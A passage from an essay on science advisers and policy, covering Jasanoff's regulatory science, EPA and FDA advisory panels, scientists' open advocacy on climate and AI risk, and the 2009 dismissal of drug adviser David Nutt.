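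Scientists could be just as inconsistent. Norton Nelson, who later chaired the executive committee of the EPA's Science Advisory Board, told a congressional subcommittee that cancer guidelines written within government would lack scientific credibility. Moments later he praised guidelines that a group of government agencies had written, and a congressman pointed out the contradiction. A 1983 National Research Council report urged agencies to keep risk assessment clearly distinct from risk management, but conceded that policy considerations "inevitably affect" some of the choices scientists make when they assess a risk.

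Jasanoff developed these observations into a book, *The Fifth Branch* (1990), whose subtitle calls science advisers "policymakers". In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she summarises the book's central claim that advisers and officials create the boundary between science and policy as they work, rather than starting with one that already exists.

Jasanoff's claim that the line is negotiated is about who has authority over a question. Someone can accept it and still believe that a chemical either causes cancer or does not, whatever a committee says. In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993), she goes further and says that scientific claims are largely "socially constructed", meaning that scientists settle on a reading of their experiments through negotiation and compromise as well as observation. But she adds that people can see that science done for regulators is especially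 open to dispute without holding a strict version of that view.

### Regulatory science

Jasanoff calls this work regulatory science, meaning research and review intended to support a regulator's decision. She contrasts it with the research science of universities, but warns that both are ideal types that real work seldom fits neatly.

| | Research science | Regulatory science |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Original and significant findings | Findings that bear on a policy |
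| **Where people do it** | Universities | Government and industry |
| **Product** | Published papers | Studies and data analyses, often unpublished |
| **Time allowed** | Open-ended | Legal deadlines and political pressure |
| **Standard of proof** | Methods that other scientists accept; statistical significance | Approved protocols and agency guidelines; legal tests such as "substantial evidence" |
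| **Who reviews it** | Other scientists | Other scientists, Congress, the courts and the press |

The deadline matters because, for a regulator, waiting is also a decision. A university researcher who is unsure about a pollutant can wait for more data, but while a regulator waits, people go on breathing the air. A US federal appeals court recognised this in 1976, when it held that the EPA could restrict an industry on imperfect knowledge because agencies "are not limited to scientific fact, to 95% certainties".

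In return, the agency had to show that it had reasoned properly by spelling out its assumptions, explaining any inconsistencies and answering contrary evidence, all in documents that an opponent's lawyers could search for weaknesses. Jasanoff calls the result deconstruction. A single finding, such as "this substance causes cancer", is shown to rest on a series of judgements about which rats to count, which statistical model to use and how to get from large doses to small ones. Findings in ordinary research could be taken apart in the same way, but other scientists usually start building on them, and after a while nobody asks how they were reached. People keep asking this about a regulator's finding because it leads to a ban or a limit instead of to further research.

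The EPA tried to protect itself by explaining more. It had seven principles for assessing cancer risk in 1972 and seventeen by 1975, and in 1985 the White House science office issued thirty-one. The arguments continued anyway. The chemical industry, the White House budget office, the scientific community and environmental groups all developed positions on how to assess cancer risk, until the scientific dispute looked much like environmental politics in general. This history suggests that an adviser needs to do more than be transparent.

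### Let the scientists decide, or let the public decide

Critics in those years accused the regulators of either doing bad science or bending science to suit politics. Jasanoff rejects both remedies these critics proposed.

Supporters of the technocratic model want independent experts to settle scientific questions away from politics and then give officials the answers. Some proposed a "science court", in which scientists would sit as judges, hear experts argue each side and rule on the facts. Governments also have reasons to like the model. Jasanoff (2005) notes in *Judgment Under Siege* that scholars have described scientists as a separate "estate" whose authority the state can use to support its policies.

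Under the democratic model, the public and its representatives decide. Its supporters point out that regulatory science is full of value judgements, and conclude that experts have no special right to make them. They want open hearings, lawsuits and representation for interested parties. David Bazelon, a prominent federal judge, repeatedly argued for open debate over technical questions in environmental cases.

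Jasanoff objects to the technocrats because the most contentious questions mix fact and value. Scientists who rule on them will bring in their own attitudes to risk, perhaps without noticing, and no voter or minister has approved those attitudes. Her objection to the democrats is more practical, since an agency needs somebody to certify that its evidence meets scientific standards. A committee that looks like a meeting of lobbyists cannot do that convincingly. When reformers proposed giving industry and environmental groups designated seats on the EPA's Science Advisory Board, scientists vigorously opposed the idea, and she thinks such proposals call for caution. Adversarial debate also tends to pick apart the evidence without giving anyone a way to settle what it shows.

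Her own view rests largely on what happened when American agencies consulted committees of scientists.

### The clean air committee and carbon monoxide

Carbon monoxide, which comes mainly from vehicle exhaust, binds to haemoglobin and reduces the oxygen blood can carry. In 1971 the EPA limited it to an average of 9 parts per million over eight hours and 35 over one hour. In 1977 Congress told the agency to review all such limits by the end of 1980 and to consult a standing committee of outside scientists and engineers, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee.

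According to GAO's *Status Of EPA's Air Quality Standards For Carbon Monoxide* (1984), a report by Congress's auditors, EPA staff prepared a survey of the research and a shorter paper that picked out what mattered for the new limits. In June 1979 the committee considered whether the survey had identified and properly evaluated the important health studies, and whether it dealt adequately with ways of measuring the gas, people's exposure to it and its global cycle. The scientists also considered a legal question, whether the survey met the requirements of the 1977 law.

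So the committee took responsibility for judging the quality of the evidence and of the agency's account of it. It left the EPA administrator to choose the limits and decide how large a margin of safety was adequate. In October 1979 it sent its formal letter of advice, which included a minority opinion from one member who questioned the scientific basis for the standards. In August 1980 the agency proposed keeping the eight-hour limit and cutting the one-hour limit to 25.

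Seven of the eight key studies behind this proposal came from Wilbert Aronow, a cardiologist at a veterans' hospital in California. He had reported that low levels of carbon monoxide harmed people with angina, a chest pain caused by heart disease. Other doctors had complained for years that his samples were small and his measurements subjective. A member of the committee defended his data as solid and irrefutable.

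In March 1983 the *Washington Post* reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had investigated Aronow's drug research. FDA inspectors had found possible falsification of records as early as 1979. They had written to the EPA in 1982, but to the wrong office. In February 1983 the committee member who wrote the minority opinion had also passed on rumours to an official, who tried to telephone the FDA, failed to get through and left for a four-week holiday. After the newspaper story, a special panel of experts examined Aronow's work on carbon monoxide. Most of his records were gone, and he had collected much of the basic data on "bits of paper". Aronow insisted that he had not falsified anything, and the panel could not tell whether he had. It advised the EPA not to rely on him.

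The EPA stopped using Aronow's studies as evidence of the lowest level that does harm, but it still cited them among the uncertainties to consider when setting the margin of safety. A margin of safety exists to cover harms that nobody has proved, so papers no longer good enough to establish a scientific fact could still influence this policy judgement. In 1985 the agency kept the 1971 limits.

The case reflects poorly on the committee. Reviewers of published research mostly check whether the conclusions follow from the reported data, and journal editors told GAO that only an audit of the underlying records would expose falsification. A good relationship between a committee and an agency cannot replace such an audit. A new study from the Health Effects Institute, a research body that the EPA and the car industry fund equally, restored some trust. The institute had three laboratories carry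 out the same experiment. The results came out in 1989 and, Jasanoff reports, caused no political controversy, even though each side had an interest in the answer.

### The pesticide panel and Alar

Alar was the trade name of daminozide, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In the 1980s the EPA's pesticide office concluded from animal tests that Alar and a substance it breaks down into posed a significant risk of cancer, and that the agency should promptly take Alar off the market. The law required the office to put its case to the Scientific Advisory Panel, a group of outside scientists. Jasanoff compares the arrangement to a court, in which the agency presented a finished case and the scientists judged it.

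The panel decided that all the animal studies were flawed and that the EPA should not use them to calculate the risk. It treated this as a scientific finding about the studies. The panel formally left the decision about Alar to the EPA, but the agency had very little left to decide once its own panel had rejected all its evidence. The EPA felt it could only ask Uniroyal, the manufacturer, to do more tests. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the agency already had enough evidence to act, and lost because they had not raised the point with the agency in time.

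Uniroyal's tests then appeared to confirm that the chemical caused cancer. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, published its own alarming estimate of the risk, which relied partly on the studies that the panel had rejected. The public believed the estimate anyway, shoppers were frightened, and Uniroyal withdrew Alar "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are Jasanoff's).

She concludes that the panel's scientific assessment had in effect taken over the agency's own role. Whether a study is good enough depends on what it is for. A flawed study may be too weak to give an exact figure for cancer deaths but strong enough to justify a temporary restriction, and somebody should have discussed with the panel which of these the agency needed. Because the scientists came across as judges who had sided with the company's experts, environmentalists suspected that industry had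 captured them.

One can read the same events more kindly. The panel may have been right that the studies were bad, and it did not yet have the later tests to give it a reason to trust them. The public might also have sided with the environmental group whatever procedure the EPA had used, because people fear a cancer risk in fruit that children eat. Even on this reading, the panel's verdict on the evidence did not give the agency a decision that people would accept.

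### Sulfites and aspartame

The FDA had more freedom to choose how it consulted scientists, and its experience with two food additives makes a useful comparison.

Sulfites stop food from discolouring. After doctors reported severe allergic reactions to them, some fatal, the FDA asked a federation of biological societies to assess the danger, and the federation appointed a panel of experts. The panel's draft report recommended warning labels. The panel then heard from consumer groups, the food industry and other scientists at a public meeting. It still thought that sulfites were safe for most people, but it had concluded that labels would not protect sensitive people everywhere they ate, so it recommended banning sulfites on some foods, especially the fresh produce in salad bars. The FDA agreed, and hardly anyone objected.

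To review the sweetener aspartame, the FDA convened something close to a science court. Three scientists sat as judges, heard scientific witnesses who disagreed, and considered only the science. They showed clearly where the experts differed, and concluded that the FDA needed more tests to find out whether aspartame caused brain tumours. The FDA overruled them and approved aspartame for certain uses without waiting for those tests. Critics questioned the panel's biases, and lawyers complained that the legal force of its findings was unclear.

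The sulfites panel recommended a policy and changed its recommendation after listening to people with a stake in it, both of which Pielke's arbiter should not do. The aspartame panel kept almost entirely to the arbiter's role and had little influence. However, aspartame was a harder case because it involved a large commercial product and an unresolved question about cancer, so the panels' procedures may not explain all of the difference in their influence.

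### Why negotiation can give a committee more authority

The EPA's two attempts to set a limit for ozone make a better comparison, because the agency and the pollutant were the same. In the late 1970s an expert panel criticised the evidence for the agency's proposed limit. The agency bypassed the panel by setting up another under Carl Shy, a scientist known to favour stricter limits. It also argued that the meaning of "adverse health effect", the phrase on which the limit depended, was a matter of policy and not for scientists to decide. As a result, the agency was sued and widely criticised, although the court upheld the limit.

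In the next review, the agency consulted the clean air committee at least twice, first about the evidence and then about the reasoning behind the proposed limit. It also let the committee discuss what counted as an adverse health effect and how to calculate the risk. The committee eventually supported a calculation method that had troubled the earlier panel. Jasanoff acknowledges that the agency had improved the method in the meantime, but from reading transcripts of the meetings, she thinks the discussions also helped win over the sceptics.

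Early conversations between scientists and the agency can help them settle questions that neither can answer well alone. One such question is whether it is an adverse effect if a runner's lungs work slightly less well for an afternoon. A doctor can say how large the change is and whether it lasts, and the agency can say what the law is meant to protect people from. If they answer separately, they will probably find at the end that they meant different things. Early conversations also let the scientists object while the agency can still change its mind, whereas a panel that sees only the finished proposal has to accept it or embarrass the agency.

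Jasanoff thinks that scientific advisers should belong to a body separate from the agency, because part of their job is to assure Congress, judges and the public that the agency has not made up its science. In 1986, when the White House budget office was holding up the EPA's new cancer guidelines, the agency could answer that its Science Advisory Board had reviewed and approved them. This answer helped to get the guidelines released, and it would have carried less weight if the board had looked like another department of the agency. Jasanoff would still let both the advisers and the agency discuss questions on the border between science and policy.

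Some of the authority that Jasanoff credits to negotiation may come from the public's mistaken belief that no negotiation took place. In 1990 a committee of the Science Advisory Board ranked the country's environmental problems. It said openly that values always would, and should, influence such rankings, and that its work was more about policy than usual. The journal *Science* nevertheless covered the report under the headline "Counting on Science at EPA". Jasanoff notes that the report had much of its authority because independent scientists had produced it. Pielke would presumably see a risk of stealth advocacy here, even though the committee hid nothing.

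Negotiation also works best on narrow questions. Jasanoff's other successful cases include formaldehyde and dioxin, two chemicals that scientists had studied thoroughly. In both cases, a limited group of experts knew the subject, and the remaining disagreement was fairly specific. The broader dispute over how to assess cancer risk in general dragged on. Jasanoff describes only a handful of cases, chosen because they were instructive, so they can show that negotiation sometimes works but not how often.

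### Serviceable truth

In *The Fifth Branch*, Jasanoff argued that a regulator and its scientists should try to produce "serviceable truth" rather than the plain truth. Knowledge is serviceable if it passes tests of scientific acceptability and can support a reasoned decision, and if people exposed to a risk can be confident that nobody has sacrificed their interests "on the altar of an impossible scientific certainty".

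Under this definition, officials can use a claim only if it is scientifically acceptable, not merely because it is convenient. Aronow's studies stopped meeting that condition once reviewers had looked for his records. Officials also cannot delay protecting people until every doubt is gone, which is roughly what environmental groups accused the EPA of doing with Alar.

Jasanoff (2015), in *Serviceable Truths*, restated the idea for courts and lawyers. She argued that they worry too much about whether the science is good and too little about what they need it for. People come to the law for justice or protection, and science should serve those ends. How far a court should defer to scientists therefore depends on how strong their knowledge is. It should defer most when the findings are about as objective as findings get. It should defer somewhat less to a consensus, and ask who did and did not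 take part in reaching it. When the evidence is uncertain and the harm could be severe and irreversible, she argued that decision-makers should stop pressing the experts to agree and instead ask who is most vulnerable, who would bear the harm, and whether the problem is framed too narrowly. When people cannot agree on what the problem is, she would sometimes let different communities keep their own answers.

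The 1990 definition protects people endangered by a product better than it protects people who need the product. In the minister's decision about the AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the definition covers everyone who could die in an epidemic, because they are exposed to a risk. It leaves out patients waiting for drugs that the model might help discover. The 2015 version covers justice and welfare more broadly, so it has room for both groups, but it includes no method for weighing their interests against each other.

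### Does it tell an adviser what to do?

Critics often complain that Jasanoff's work explains what happens to advisers without helping them. If the line between science and policy is always up for negotiation, an adviser might reasonably ask where to draw it in practice. Pielke at least gives advisers four roles to choose from.

Most of Jasanoff's practical advice is for the people who set up advisory committees. They should pick scientists with a range of scientific and philosophical outlooks, since no scientist is free of values. They should let the committee, the agency and other interested people talk rather than cross-examine one another, and they should start early and consult repeatedly if they can afford to. If they cannot, they might ask the committee to make the first assessment of the risk, as the FDA did with sulfites. Judges should be reluctant to interfere when a committee has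 already made the agency examine its evidence closely, and more assertive when the committee and the agency disagree. She also admits that repeated meetings cost money, and that letting an agency balance a committee informally gives it a lot of freedom to choose friendly members.

Jasanoff's account is also useful to an individual adviser. Suppose the minister asks whether the AI model gives "meaningful" help to a novice who wants to make a weapon. As with "adverse" in the ozone case, no biologist can say from the data alone whether the laboratory trial's estimate, a factor of about 1.4, is meaningful. An adviser following Jasanoff would ask the minister, before the next trial, how large an effect would change the decision and how sure the government needs to be. They would then record what they agreed and which of them decided it. This is more than an arbiter would do, but it does not require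 the adviser to recommend anything.

### Can it tell fair negotiation from manipulation?

A more serious worry is that the account might excuse cheating. In 1983 a congressional investigation revealed a "hit list" of scientists whom EPA staff had allegedly considered too sympathetic to the environment to appoint to the Science Advisory Board. Two years earlier the agency had defended its relaxed policy on formaldehyde by appealing to a "science court" made up mostly of industry experts and its own staff. If negotiation alone sets the line between science and policy, perhaps both episodes count as hard negotiation rather than cheating.

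Political actors can redraw the boundary of acceptable science even in the name of openness. The first Trump administration issued what it called a science transparency rule for the EPA. According to *America's Energy Gamble*, the rule would have stopped the government from considering epidemiological studies that had linked pollution to ill health. A federal court threw it out in 2021. Critics who say only that all such boundaries are negotiable would have had trouble explaining what was wrong with the rule.

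Jasanoff can explain it, because she does not judge a boundary only by whether it prevails. In *Serviceable Truths* she asks what rules gave the experts their authority, whether those rules are open and understandable, and who was left out. Her example is Germany's parliament, which sets up commissions on technical subjects and lets the parties appoint members in proportion to their seats. An American review called this a weakness. Jasanoff replies that letting scientific bodies nominate the experts is also a political choice, though a less visible one, and that the Germans at least know whom to hold accountable. The hit list clearly fails her test, because it was secret and excluded people for the conclusions they might reach.

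Her cases suggest a further test, which is whether the experts could have decided against the agency. When the EPA returned to formaldehyde later in the 1980s, the industry had new evidence that the chemical was less dangerous to people than to rats, which the agency wanted to disregard for the time being. The Science Advisory Board would not accept the agency's claim that the evidence was too weak without better support, so the agency put the question to a new panel of experts. That panel agreed with the agency but could have disagreed. By contrast, the agency chose Shy's panel and the earlier science court because it could guess what they would say.

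These tests can detect crude manipulation, but they help less when an agency appoints a reasonably varied panel, holds open meetings and still gets the science wrong, as more or less happened with carbon monoxide. In such cases Jasanoff has to rely on her other condition, that the knowledge must be scientifically acceptable. In practice, more scientists have to judge whether it is, such as the reviewers who went looking for Aronow's records. Those reviewers were doing much the same job as Pielke's arbiter.

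## The case for open advocacy by scientists

Pielke and Jasanoff write mostly about experts whom a government has asked for help. Some scientists argue for a particular policy without being asked, because they think people will be harmed if scientists only report the facts. Pielke does not object as long as they do it openly. These scientists give several reasons, and one can accept some and reject others.

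### The duty to warn

Romm and Hansen's *The Courage to Fight Climate Change* (2013), the text of two speeches at a prize ceremony, contains a simple version of this argument. Joseph Romm, a climate writer, says that a doctor who finds early emphysema in a smoker and does not urge the patient to quit is guilty of malpractice. Yet a climatologist who makes a similar diagnosis for the planet and urges people to give up fossil fuels, he says, is called an alarmist.

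The argument is that an expert who knows of a serious danger that others cannot see for themselves has a duty to warn them, since speaking up does the expert little harm compared with the harm silence may do to everyone else. A doctor can go straight from diagnosis to remedy because nearly all patients want to live and doctors know what giving up smoking does. The people a climatologist warns want many different things, and a climatologist has no special knowledge of taxes or power grids. The duty to warn therefore supports speaking about the danger and its urgency much more strongly than it supports advocating any particular remedy.

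James Hansen, whom Romm was introducing, directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and over 25 years went from warning about climate change to campaigning for action on it. In 1988 he told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent certain that pollution was already warming the Earth, and afterwards he told reporters that lawmakers had to "stop waffling", according to Craig (2008) in Columbia University's magazine. Fischer, in *Scientific American*, dates his turn to campaigning to 2004, when he realised that governments' policies did not reflect the danger his results showed. In 2008 he testified in England for six Greenpeace activists who had tried to shut down a coal-fired power station, and the jury acquitted them. Police arrested him at protests against coal mining in 2009 and 2010. Earthjustice's *Renowned Scientist Quits NASA Over Climate* reported that he retired from NASA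 in 2013, after 46 years, to spend his time on activism and court cases.

Common Dreams' *Ratcliffe Coal Trial* (2010) reports that Hansen, at another trial of activists, said he had spoken out because he did not want his grandchildren to tell him that "you understood what was happening but you never made it clear". This amounts to a duty to warn, but by 2013 he was asking for much more. In his prize speech he proposed a rising fee on fossil fuels, with all the money shared equally among legal residents. He dismissed the trading of carbon permits as "trickery and gimmicks", and said that the government was not competent to choose the best technologies. Someone could accept all of Hansen's climate science and still prefer to spend the revenue from a fee on railways.

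In an interview with Copsey in *Reflections of a climate veteran (2)*, Hansen defended his activism by saying that "scientists can be objective about the implications of science for policy". This claim is close to the strong linear model and is the weakest part of his case. His openness is a better defence, since few people who heard the speech could have mistaken his views on government spending for scientific findings.

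### The rights of a citizen

The climate scientist Simon Donner writes in *Finding the balance between science and values in public engagement* that scientists are "also citizens, voters, taxpayers, parents, children and homeowners". A coal company's lobbyist may argue for coal, and it would be odd to require silence only from the scientist who measured what coal does to the air. This argument applies even if the danger is small or the scientist is wrong, because citizens may argue for bad policies too.

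The argument that scientists have the same right to speak as other citizens is the easiest to accept, but not much follows from it. A virologist has one vote and no more right than a bus driver to decide how much risk the country should run. A virologist who signs a petition as "Professor" is also using authority earned on one question to influence the answer to another. Nor does the right to speak entitle a scientist to any particular job.

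### Silence and the status quo

When experts keep quiet, existing policy continues and other people argue about it without them. Suppose the minister who could block the AI model hears no recommendation and does nothing. The developer then releases it, so an adviser who declined to take a side has in practice helped those who wanted it released. But if the law had required the minister's approval for release, the same silence would have kept the model off the market. Silence favours the default outcome, which may or may not be the dangerous one.

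It also matters who else is talking to policymakers. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, cites a count of the European Commission's senior-level meetings on AI in 2023. Of 97 meetings, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

Stephen Schneider, a Stanford climatologist, used a related argument against people who wanted to wait for more certainty. Warming might turn out milder or worse than expected, so uncertainty alone is no reason to wait. In a paper quoted at length by Curry (2011), in *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change*, Chris Russill calls this argument "clear, compelling, and correct". He is right, but the argument does not show that acting is better than waiting, because action has costs too. Scientists can also speak up without becoming advocates.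 A science arbiter, for example, can correct a serious mistake by telling a minister that "no significant difference" does not mean "safe", without recommending anything.

### Declaring one's values

Schneider is now associated with a remark he made to *Discover* magazine in 1989. He said that he and his colleagues had promised as scientists to tell the whole truth, with all the doubts and caveats, but that as human beings they also wanted to reduce the risk of a disaster. That required public support and therefore media coverage, so "we have to offer up scary scenarios" and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

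Critics often left out the ending of Schneider's remark about the balance between honesty and effectiveness. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in the newsletter of the American Physical Society, quoted him as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth", which he had never said. Schneider replied in the same newsletter that he had been complaining about soundbites, which give a scientist no time to cover either the caveats or the full range of threats. His later conduct supports him. Still, talking of a balance implies that a scientist can become more effective by being less honest, so his critics had some reason to worry about what he did say.

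His solution was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back up short statements with longer articles and books. One metaphor compared the climate to loaded dice, because greenhouse gases make a hot summer more likely but no single hot summer proves that the dice are loaded. He also urged scientists to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, whereas "what to do" is a choice about values. He did this himself in a television debate shortly before his death in 2010, when he told a sceptical audience member that a scientist's job was only to report the risk. He then said that he would not take a 10 percent risk with the planet's life support, and added, "That's my personal values and I always say that."

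A listener who is less cautious than Schneider can accept his estimate of the odds and ignore his advice. Experts who present themselves as neutral also have to choose what to mention, but they don't help listeners separate their estimates from their values. Donner once complained that a newspaper article by Pielke about hurricanes was misleading because of what it omitted. Pielke cheerfully replied "Guilty" on Twitter, since most aspects of preparing for hurricanes had not fitted into his 700 words.

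Judith Curry, a climate scientist who thinks Schneider did harm as well as good, objects that the double bind arises only for scientists who try to influence policy, not for those who just explain their latest result to a journalist. She is right about most results, but less so about a laboratory trial that a minister is waiting for. A more serious problem is that when experts declare their values, listeners still cannot tell how much those values affected the odds they give. If a very cautious expert puts a risk at 10 percent, the listener cannot tell whether a bolder expert with the same evidence would have said 2 percent.

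### Lindblom's thoughtful partisan

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that nobody could give neutral advice. No expert has the time, the information or the freedom from values to work out which policy is in the public interest, so all analysis serves some groups better than others. As Dotson explains, Lindblom wanted experts to accept this and become "thoughtful partisans". They would take a side and be honest with the data, as a good issue advocate does, but look for proposals their opponents could tolerate instead of pressing for one policy.

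Lindblom thought politics was less orderly than Pielke's picture of officials choosing from a broker's list. Groups form alliances, break them and adapt to each other, and they often solve a problem before any official decides. Dotson's best example is the Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts. The state charges companies a fee for using toxic chemicals. The fee alone might tempt them to hide their use or switch to a less well-known poison, but the institute's scientists help them find safer, affordable substitutes. The scientists plainly want companies to use fewer toxic chemicals, but they do not have to win an argument about exactly how dangerous each one is, as the regulators of Alar tried and failed to do.

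A thoughtful partisan who wanted to block the AI model might work with the developer on a way to release it only to vetted laboratories, an option that a broker would only mention. Dotson admits that this approach tends to produce small steps. Small steps are useful if each one removes some of the danger, as with toxic chemicals, but they will not satisfy someone who thinks that even a restricted release could start an epidemic.

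### Candour about AI

Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI think their colleagues are too timid to be useful advocates. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest concern anyone raised was that future AIs might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might begin to wipe out humanity within three years.

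Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that listeners notice when speakers seem ashamed of a belief, and take it less seriously. He particularly dislikes it when people who mainly fear superintelligence say only that terrorists should not get biological weapons. This is a good point about honesty as well as tactics. If the minister's adviser talked only about weapons but was mostly afraid of losing control of AI, the minister would not be weighing the adviser's main reason for concern. Soares does not ask anyone to be rude, and thinks it fine to tell a senator, "you don't have to agree with me".

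Soares has weaker evidence that candour works. He urged the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, to say explicitly that AI could cause human extinction. They did not, and the governor vetoed the bill. A friend who helped to draft it concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too mild, because politicians took it for an attempt by big companies to keep out competitors. He admits that the veto is consistent with both views.

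He puts more weight on the praise his book received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached roughly seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised it privately would do so in public. The endorsements show that some eminent people will listen to a blunt warning, but they are little evidence of whether a legislature will act on one.

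The head of CeSIA goes further and argues that political will is now scarcer than research. Experts already know of useful precautions that governments have not made compulsory, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The United States has about 3.6 researchers on AI governance for every advocate. CeSIA searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that 518 mentioned "cyber", 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover". The search matched exact words, and a reader later pointed out that about 7 percent of the submissions raised some concern about loss of control.

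The think tank's head blames self-censorship for part of this. About ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, made a joint submission to another consultation. The submission named no specific risk because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign it. The campaigner Connor Leahy made a similar complaint about an update to the international report that Yoshua Bengio chairs.

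The author runs an advocacy organisation and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. The argument rests partly on a forecast by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45 percent to 7 percent. Greenblatt has since raised the 7 percent figure to 19 percent. It is plausible that such an agreement would reduce the risk, but the figures are one person's judgements. The author also concedes that organisations known for advocacy find it harder to get into technical and diplomatic meetings, and sensibly suggests that some people work inside institutions while others campaign outside, rather than everyone doing both.

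### Keeping to one's subject

A staff member of ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI, gives experts narrower advice in *Your hot takes are killing your credibility* (2026). It distinguishes "influencers", whose audiences care about their opinions on everything, from "professionals", whose audiences want to hear about one subject. It says professionals should not comment publicly on any other political controversy. If a well-known AI expert takes a side on one, half the audience may stop listening, and the AI industry can use the remark to discredit everyone else who warns about AI.

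Readers objected that audiences are good at guessing what an expert is leaving out, and that professionals who stuck to their subject had not done well in arguments over climate change and vaccines. One noted that the American defence secretary had just attacked effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about AI, and concluded that AI was becoming a partisan subject whatever experts did.

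The advice is probably sound, but it gives experts no way to tell where their expertise ends. The author says that a professional's role is to warn about AI risk, answer questions about it "and present solutions". An expert could follow this advice fully while being a full-time advocate. Solutions such as an international ban raise questions of diplomacy, economics and policing, about which a computer scientist may know no more than a minister.

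### The dismissal of David Nutt

British law puts illegal drugs into three classes, with the heaviest maximum penalties for class A. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a committee of outside experts, advises the home secretary on how to classify each drug. In 2008 the council recommended leaving cannabis in class C, but the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved it up to class B. She cited public perception, the needs of the police and the possible danger to young people, and said the government "must err on the side of caution".

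In July 2009 the council's unpaid chair, the psychiatrist David Nutt, gave a lecture at King's College London on how to compare the harms of drugs. Much of the published version, *Estimating drug harms* (Nutt, 2009), is straightforward reporting. People who smoke cannabis are about 2.6 times as likely as others to have a psychotic-like experience, whereas tobacco smokers are about 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. To prevent one episode of schizophrenia, the government would have to stop about 5,000 men in their early twenties from ever using cannabis.

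He also attacked Smith's reasoning. He said the precautionary principle "misleads" and probably devalues evidence, and that moving a drug into a higher class might even make it more attractive. The council had wanted to move ecstasy from class A to class B, and he said the scientists had "won the intellectual argument" but not the decision.

Nutt ranked 20 drugs by harm. Alcohol came fifth, tobacco ninth, cannabis eleventh and ecstasy eighteenth, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, which hosted the lecture. But such a ranking depends on the weight given to each kind of harm. Three American researchers later argued in the journal *Addiction* that nobody can reduce the harms of drugs to a single scale (Medical Xpress, 2011). Nutt had partly conceded this, calling his nine categories of harm arbitrary, though sensible, and suggesting that experts and the public should agree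 on the weights together, as they had in a consultation on nuclear waste. Scientists were unlikely to win an argument that depended partly on weights nobody had yet agreed on.

The centre published the lecture on 29 October. The next day Alan Johnson, who had succeeded Smith, dismissed Nutt, writing, "I cannot have public confusion between scientific advice and policy" (Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*). Johnson later said that he respected Nutt's views but that "he cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy" (Times Higher Education, *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*). The opposition's home affairs spokesman agreed with the decision.

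Many scientists objected to Johnson's dismissal of Nutt. According to *Reefer madness* (Krebs, 2009), the science minister, the government's chief scientific adviser and the president of the Royal Society all disapproved. Krebs, a former head of the Food Standards Agency, also told The Independent that ministers took a "pick and mix" approach, claiming to be bound by scientific advice when it suited them. Jones, a Labour MP, asked Johnson in a letter, *Scientific Advice and Government* (2009), why he had not simply defended his policy. She pointed out that cannabis use among people aged 16 to 24 had fallen from 25.3 to 18 percent while the drug was in class C, though Nutt had said that nobody knew whether reclassification caused the fall.

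Garside, in *Open letter to the Home Secretary*, argued on behalf of the centre that Nutt had spoken as a professor at Imperial College and had never given the impression of speaking for the council. The publicity and the published text did describe him only as a professor. But in the text he repeatedly uses "we" to mean the council, including when he discusses drugs it was still reviewing. Johnson therefore had some grounds for saying that a chair "cannot avoid appearing to implicate the Council".

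Nutt's defenders had the better case on whether he was entitled to speak. He knew the evidence, thought the policy was doing harm, and said so under his own name. But none of the arguments for advocacy shows that he should also have kept the job of telling the home secretary what the evidence meant. He could have met a duty to warn after leaving the council, and a citizen's right to speak does not include a right to chair a committee. If he had declared his values, people could have allowed for them when weighing his advice, but an arbiter is supposed to give advice that both sides can use without making that allowance.

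Nutt has a strong defence. The council had reached its view of cannabis before he gave the lecture, so his campaign cannot have biased it. And if ministers can dismiss any adviser who publicly disagrees with them, they will end up with advisers who agree with them or keep quiet. So a minister should not be the only judge of whether an adviser has become too partisan, though some advisers may still become so. The council might have kept Nutt as a member and found a chair who had not just accused the government of devaluing evidence.

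Five members of the council eventually resigned, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies. On 10 November the council met Johnson, who promised to give it written reasons if he rejected its advice again. The government then drafted principles of scientific advice, which said that ministers and advisers should "work together to reach a shared position", as quoted in the British Ecological Society's *Principles on Scientific Advice to Government Published*. Dyer (2010) reported in *Scientists protest against proposals on advisory group membership* that eminent scientists protested against the government's proposals. The phrase does not appear in the version the government adopted in March 2010. Under the final rules, advisers are free to speak but should make clear in what capacity they are doing so, and a minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet the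 chair first.

These rules would have protected most of what Nutt said, but a minister could still have cited the clause that neither side should "undermine mutual trust". The rules also apply only to independent advisers. A professor on an outside committee could rely on them to say publicly that the minister was wrong to release the AI model. Civil servants and other employed advisers, including a ministry's own chief scientific adviser, come under separate codes of conduct instead.

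## Can an adviser keep facts and values apart?

When Alan Johnson dismissed David Nutt to avoid confusion "between scientific advice and policy", he assumed that people can tell the two apart. Pielke's arbiter and honest broker depend on the same assumption, since both have to report facts without taking a side.

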